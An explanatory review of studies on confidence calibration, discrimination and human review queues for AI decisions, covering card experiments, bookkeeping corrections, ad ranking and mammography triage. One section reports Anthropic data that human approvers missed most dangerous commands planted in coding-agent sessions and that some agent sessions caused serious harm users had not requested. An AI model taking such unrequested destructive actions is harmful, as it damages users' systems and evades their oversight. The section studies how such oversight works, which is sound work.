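*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 participants. In each round, a computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the color of the drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

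Three groups used the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by changing which 21 cards people tended to see. One group saw a fair sample, one saw a sample skewed away from the AI's probability, and one saw a sample skewed toward it. Alignment was worst in the group whose sample was skewed toward the AI's probability, where the largest violation was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the fair sample.

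The researchers judged each guess by whether it was the better bet for that pile, not by whether it matched the card drawn. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a measure is used. A doctor who diagnoses melanoma when it is the most likely explanation has reasoned well, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

When participants' first guess was the worse bet, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The AI was equally calibrated in all three groups, so calibration can't explain the difference.

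Alignment may not be the whole explanation either, because skewing the cards toward the AI's probability also tends to make the person and the AI wrong in the same rounds. If a pile is mostly black but the AI's probability of red is 0.54, a skewed sample can also make red look more likely, and the AI then confirms the person's mistake.

A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards skewed in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's probabilities using other people's confidence in similar rounds. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants chose the better bet about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already the better bet, but weak otherwise. The researchers expect a larger gain from more calibration data or finer groups. Improving the scores has so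 far had a much smaller effect than changing what people see.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a system. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can use perfect alignment to find the best policy more efficiently. In data from two studies with people, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when only a weaker form of alignment held.

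### Exaggerated confidence that improved decisions

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested the effect of deliberately making good scores worse. It used the same four kinds of task. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their mark, which they did about half of the time.

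The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find a better way of displaying confidence. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, the confidence shown for the recommended answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(α|A| + β))).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the advice unchanged. A larger β raises the minimum confidence, which is 0.73 when β = 1, for example. The recommended answer stays the same. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) gives the example of showing 80% instead of 70%.

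In the main test, 50 new participants per task saw either the original or the exaggerated advice, chosen at random. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks, by about 2 to 6 percentage points according to Stanford HAI. In a repeat with UK participants, the gain was 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

These results show that people gave good advice too little weight, not that calibration is harmful. In the first round of data collection, people judged 64% of the paintings correctly on their own and 76% after seeing advice that was right about 90% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the advice. Stanford HAI reports that people were much less likely to change their answer when the advice had a confidence of 60–70% than when it had 80–90%. Exaggerating the confidence therefore led people to rely more on advice that was more accurate than they were. If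 the advice had been less accurate than they were, exaggeration could have made their decisions worse.

Some of their reluctance was also reasonable. The researchers had given the first participants no feedback on individual answers and had told them that the advice was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy on paintings and cities. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or study whether people adapt over time, as someone might by discounting a score of "80%" after learning that it means 70%. The researchers acknowledge that the altered scores can mislead people and don't recommend the method for practical use.

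As long as α is above zero, exaggerating the scores keeps the cases in the same order, so the same ones belong in a fixed-size queue. An operator who displays exaggerated scores should still keep the original ones for setting thresholds and estimating how many errors remain.

### Separating discrimination from accuracy

Vodrahalli and colleagues changed the scores but not their order. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied the order, which cognitive scientists call metacognitive sensitivity. They first modeled mathematically an ideal person who knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. This person is right with probability h on every case and follows the AI only when the AI's probability of being right is at least h.

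The model assumes that the log-odds of the AI's confidence follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Let d be the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the AI has accuracy θ, the final accuracy is

h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], with r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2.

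Here logit x means ln(x/(1 − x)). The person overrides a share Φ(r) of the AI's correct answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones. The first term counts the cases where the person overrides the AI and is right, and the second counts the correct AI answers the person keeps.

Li and Steyvers then tested the idea on 110 people. Participants watched a three-second animation and judged which of four colors had the most dots. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their own answer. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. The last column shows the formula's result using that figure.

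| AI accuracy | AI's AUROC | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal person's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

With AI accuracy fixed at 66%, better discrimination raised people's final accuracy by 11 percentage points, about two-thirds of the gain an ideal person would get. Participants could slightly exceed the formula's value in two rows because their chance of being right varied between trials and they had some sense of when they were right.

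The study doesn't show how much calibration contributes, because it didn't vary calibration separately and its formula leaves calibration out. The formula assumes an ideal person who already knows what each confidence level means. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn this. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants had no such feedback, which may be one reason the size of the numbers mattered to them.

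Li and Steyvers's *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier version of the work, combined 145 people's labels for distorted photographs with those of 20 versions of image classifiers, without showing the people any scores. For each image, a rule recalibrated the person's and the classifier's confidence, converting each into observed accuracy so that the two could be compared. It then chose the label with the higher observed accuracy. The results closely followed the formula, with a correlation of 0.92.

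Discrimination also matters for review queues, because the queue consists of the cases that the score ranks lowest. In the experiment, the AI with 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 helped people more than an AI with 66% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50. This result does not always hold for a queue, because a person who receives advice can correct any wrong answer, but a reviewer can correct only the answers in the queue. Suppose a perfect reviewer can check only 10% of the answers. Even if every review finds an error, the first AI leaves errors in 35% of all answers. The second leaves them in about 31%, even though its queue is no better than a random selection. The first AI becomes the better choice only when the reviewer can check more than about a sixth of the answers.

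### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A system can also give a person a list of plausible answers instead of one answer and a confidence score. Conformal prediction builds such lists to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor remotely examining photographs of skin conditions. For one photograph, the list might contain pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a type of lymphoma.

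The usual method starts with cases whose correct answers are known. Suppose there are 99 such photographs:

1. For each photograph, subtract the model's probability for the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model found the correct diagnosis unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.93.
3. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.07.

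If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The list of diagnoses narrows down what a reviewer has to consider and may include a dangerous condition that a single best guess would leave out. But it doesn't show how likely each one is, so the reviewer still has to decide between them.

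The 90% is an average over cases, as with calibration. A method that listed every known disease for a random 90% of the photographs and nothing for the rest would have 90% coverage and be as useless as Scorer A. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe these guarantees as "individualized". No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Some versions guarantee it within specified groups, but they need more data.

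Average coverage can be especially misleading for triage. A natural rule is to accept the model's answer when the list contains only one diagnosis and send the other cases to a doctor. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs get a single diagnosis and the other 500 get three. With 90% coverage, 100 lists lack the correct diagnosis. If all the three-diagnosis lists include the correct one, all 100 failures are among the single diagnoses, and 20% of the answers that nobody reviews are wrong. An operator who uses this rule should measure the error rate of the accepted cases separately.

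### How a displayed score affects the reviewer

Showing people a confidence score can change how well they judge a case. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the puzzles.

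The researchers called a piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated advice. But a single piece of advice can't be calibrated. The labels record whether confidence matched correctness on each puzzle, which is closer to discrimination. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

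The mistakes people made are more relevant to a review queue. They were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice when the advice had high confidence. They also tended to reject correct advice that had low confidence and keep their own wrong answer.

A queue sorted by confidence consists almost entirely of low-confidence decisions. If reviewers see the scores and react as these participants did, they will correct more of the system's errors but also spoil more of its correct decisions, so both a and b would rise in the formula for the value of review. Among Scorer B's doubtful cases, 42% of decisions are wrong, so the increase in b would apply to the larger group, the 58% that are correct. Fregosi and colleagues did not test a queue, and reviewers who know that every case is doubtful may react differently.

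*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved toward the AI's stated confidence. This shift could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on people's decisions reduced the effect. An operator who adjusts scores to fit reviewers' self-confidence may therefore need to measure it again after the reviewers have worked with the system.

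None of these experiments measured which cases people would choose to check with limited time. Researchers could measure this by letting participants open only some of the cases and comparing their choices with the cases where a review would have helped. They could also give two groups the same queue and show the scores to only one group, to separate choosing cases from judging them.

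## Records from systems in use

The operator of a working system, unlike a researcher with a labeled benchmark, usually learns of an error only if someone reviews the case or the error causes trouble later. Records from such systems cover real cases and real reviewers, but often provide no way to count the errors the reviewers missed.

### Corrections on an accounting platform

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied a platform where a model sorts businesses' financial transactions into categories and bookkeepers check the results. Over six months, 483 reviewers made 541,621 checks, confirming the model's answer in 71% and correcting it in the rest. Because the record has a human answer for each check, the researchers could simulate a smaller review budget and count the corrections it would have missed.

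The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.662 for separating confirmed cases from corrected ones. Recalibration fixed its calibration but raised the AUROC only to 0.672. The researchers trained a separate predictor of whether a person would confirm the model's answer. It used the model's confidence, past confirmation rates for the vendor, the category and the business, and how unusual the amount was for that vendor. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.845 and an ECE of 0.037 on businesses absent from its training data.

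When 20% of the cases went to people, selecting cases by confidence left 36.3% of the corrections unreviewed, and selecting them with the predictor left 29.1%. Of the cases the predictor selected, 92.5% were corrections, which implies that people had corrected about 26% of all cases in this test. The table converts these figures to counts per 1,000 cases.

| How the 200 cases for review are chosen | Corrections in the queue | Corrections left unreviewed |
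|---|---|---|
| At random | 52 | 209 |
| Lowest confidence | 166 | 95 |
| Lowest score from the predictor | 185 | 76 |
| With perfect hindsight | 200 | 61 |

Sinha and Pandey's figures suggest that the better queue came from better discrimination, although they credit calibration and write that the difference is "not the amount of information but its calibration". Each queue took the 20% of cases with the lowest scores, so only the order of the scores mattered, and recalibrating the confidence scores without changing their order would have left the confidence queue the same. The predictor also had more information, such as the vendor's history. The disagreement is partly over words, because Sinha and Pandey call a reviewer well calibrated if the reviewer corrects the model when, and only when, it is wrong, which is closer to discrimination.

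The AUROCs, however, don't fit the budget figures. In the pile of 1,000, the confidence queue holds 166 of the 261 corrected cases and 34 of the 739 confirmed ones. The other 705 confirmed cases all rank above those 166, so 61% of all pairs of a confirmed and a corrected case are in the right order. Pairs with both cases inside the queue make up only another 3%. For the AUROC to be as low as 0.662, only about 7% to 16% of the pairs with both cases outside the queue could be in the right order, compared with half if the order were random. The predictor's AUROC and budget figure are compatible only if its order outside the queue is close to random, which is possible but odd for a score that put so many corrected cases in its queue.

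The two sets of figures therefore probably describe different cases. When Sinha and Pandey built the predictor, they left out bookkeepers who had never corrected anything for a given business, but they may have included them in the budget test. Many cases may also have had the same confidence, and the tie-breaking rule may have happened to put corrected ones first. Both comparisons favor the predictor over confidence, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

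The budget test also counts every correction as a model error and every confirmation as a correct answer, so if a bookkeeper confirms an error, the test counts it as correct. To judge the reviewers, the researchers treat a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturns it. This is a weak stand-in for the truth, because a correction that nobody reopens also counts as right. They acknowledge that overconfident colleagues could leave a wrong correction in place. The researchers include staff of a company, Docyt, and the data come from a commercial platform's internal logs. They have designed a randomized test of the routing but have not yet reported results.

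### Calibration lost between the model and the decision

The accounting model's scores went straight to the simulated queue. In many systems, other components remove some cases first. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this filtering can ruin a score's calibration even when nobody has altered the score.

Advertising staff at Microsoft studied a model that estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Filters then discard some of the ads, and an auction uses the same probabilities to rank the rest and reject weak ones. In the two regions they studied, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.016 and 0.019 at the point where the model produced the scores, and 0.078 and 0.081 just before the auction.

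For example, suppose a bank's model gives 1,000 payment decisions a confidence of 0.90, and 900 of them are correct (numbers adapted from an example in the paper). A separate rule, which uses account histories that the model isn't given, clears 800 payments to familiar recipients and sends the other 200 to the fraud team. If the model's decisions are wrong for 40 of those 200, its accuracy on the payments the team reviews is only 80%, although each decision still has a confidence of 0.90.

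For a group of decisions with the same calibrated confidence c, the size of the error is

accuracy of the cases kept − c = Cov(z, A) / P(A = 1),

where z is 1 for a correct decision and A is 1 for a case that the rule keeps. In the example, the covariance is 0.16 − 0.9 × 0.2, or −0.02. Dividing by the 0.2 chance of being kept gives −0.10.

Selection does not distort calibration if it depends only on the score and chance. For example, a rule that keeps every decision scored below 0.95 keeps both the correct and the wrong decisions scored 0.90, so 90% of those are still correct. The error arises when the rule uses information that helps predict the outcome beyond what the score provides. In the advertising system, this effect accounted for nearly all of the average error before the auction. The scores were too high by 7.3 and 7.8 percentage points, and selection among ads with similar scores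 contributed 7.5 and 7.0 points, respectively.

Somani and colleagues recalibrated the scores on ads that had survived the filters, then ran a live test for 20 days on 5% of searches. The ECE before the auction fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. Among the ads shown to people, it fell by 63% and 80%. The system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, which the researchers attribute mainly to the removal of irrelevant ads whose scores had been too high. Revenue did not change significantly.

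Nobody reviewed individual ads in this test, so it provides no evidence about errors caught, but it is relevant to fixed review thresholds. In the bank's case, a rule to review every decision with confidence below 0.85 would skip all 200 payments, although one in five is wrong. Recalibrating on the payments left after clearing would make the threshold work, but a fraud team that always takes the 50 lowest-ranked cases would need the account histories that the clearing rule used.

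### Which agent actions people stop

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, which makes the user a reviewer of individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for the work.

An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all commands are harmless or that people approve them without reading. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and an automatic check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped only six of the commands that the automatic check let through, so the two together would have missed 110.

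The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reviewers thus seem less likely to correct an error as the number of reviews grows. They may therefore catch more errors in a short queue than in a longer one that includes all the same cases. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

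The automatic check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and does not use the agent's confidence. When it finds such an action, the agent finds another way or asks the user. This is closer to choosing cases by potential harm, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this rule from the effects of other differences between the check and a person.

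Anthropic also reports that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. But these percentages come only from sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. They don't measure how much harm occurred in unflagged sessions, or whether the flagging worked equally well for both kinds of session. All of these figures come from the vendor, which was promoting the product.

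Experienced users are less likely to approve each action individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

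The logs don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Whether a person interrupted is therefore a poor label for whether the agent succeeded or made an error.

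Across the wider range of agents that companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes may be more likely. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex coding tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A model made all these classifications, and Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying conversations.

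*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of people who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. The rest had no such record to search later for missed errors.

### Mammograms that the AI called normal

Missed errors are easier to see in breast screening, because in some programs people read every image whatever the AI's score. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany. The software tagged an examination as normal if its score for suspicious signs was very low. If the score was very high and a radiologist had called the images unsuspicious, the software showed an alert to recheck them. The other examinations had no tag.

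The makers set the two thresholds on older images, aiming to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. The scores therefore didn't have to be calibrated probabilities.

The software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, or 56.7%. Radiologists still read them and found 45 cancers, 1.6% of the 2,881 found in the whole study. Screening would have missed at least those 45 if nobody had read the tagged images. In the group where radiologists used the software, the alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer.

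The true number of cancers among the tagged images may be higher than 45, because the tag affected how radiologists read them. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations, while radiologists using other viewers found 0.23. The difference could be due to chance, to how radiologists chose which images to read with the software, or to hurried reading. The number of cancers among the 1,156 women whose radiologists rejected the alert is also unknown. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the participants for two to three years. Some of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

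*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI sent each examination to one or two readers and helped them find suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and followed them to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due (or within two years of a last screening). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This was enough to show that the AI-supported system did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the margin set in advance. The trial tested the whole system, so it doesn't separate the effect of choosing one or two readers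 from that of helping them find suspicious areas.

### Finding errors in the cases nobody opened

A triage system can look much better than it is if its operator judges it by errors that reviewers have already found. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that, in Norwegian screening, the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 38% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A hospital that counted only the cancers its own readers had found would arrive at the 93% figure. Some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening, so no system could have caught them all.

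The problem gets worse once triage is in use, because most new labels then come from the review queue. Suppose the accounting platform began to accept 80% of its model's answers without review and recorded them as confirmed. If the model was often wrong about a vendor's transactions but they were rarely reviewed, the vendor would build up a good confirmation rate. The predictor uses that rate, so it would send even fewer of the vendor's transactions to a bookkeeper.

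The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases that were not selected for review. If 5% of the sampled cases are wrong, about 5% of all the unreviewed cases are wrong, within sampling error. Somani and colleagues similarly drew 25,000 labeled ads per region at each of three stages, including ads that later stages discarded. Without those labels, they could not have distinguished errors in the model from errors caused by selection.

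A useful sample can take a lot of reviewing. With Scorer B from the earlier example, 58 errors remain among 900 decisions after 100 reviews. A random sample of another 100 would contain about six of them, and the 95% range for the estimated total would be roughly 17 to 99. The audit would double the reviewers' work and give only a rough count. An operator can spread the work out by reviewing a few random cases each week and pooling the results, as long as the system and its cases stay much the same.

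When errors are rare, a random sample of practical size contains almost none. At the rate the German radiologists found, a sample of 1,000 mammograms tagged as normal would have about a one in six chance of containing any cancer. Finding ten cancers would take about 58,000 examinations. Screening programs can instead wait for interval cancers to appear, but an accountant can't expect later events to expose a wrongly categorized payment.

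An operator can improve the sample by auditing more of the cases where a missed error would be expensive, such as large payments. Each unreviewed case needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the operator weights each error found by 1 divided by that chance. If the audit covers one in ten large payments and one in 100 small ones, an error found in a large payment counts as ten errors, and an error found in a small payment counts as 100.

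The auditor's accuracy also matters. The German radiologists read images faster when they carried a "normal" tag, and an auditor who knows the system was confident may do the same. Mixing the random cases into the ordinary queue, with the scores and tags hidden, would reduce that risk.
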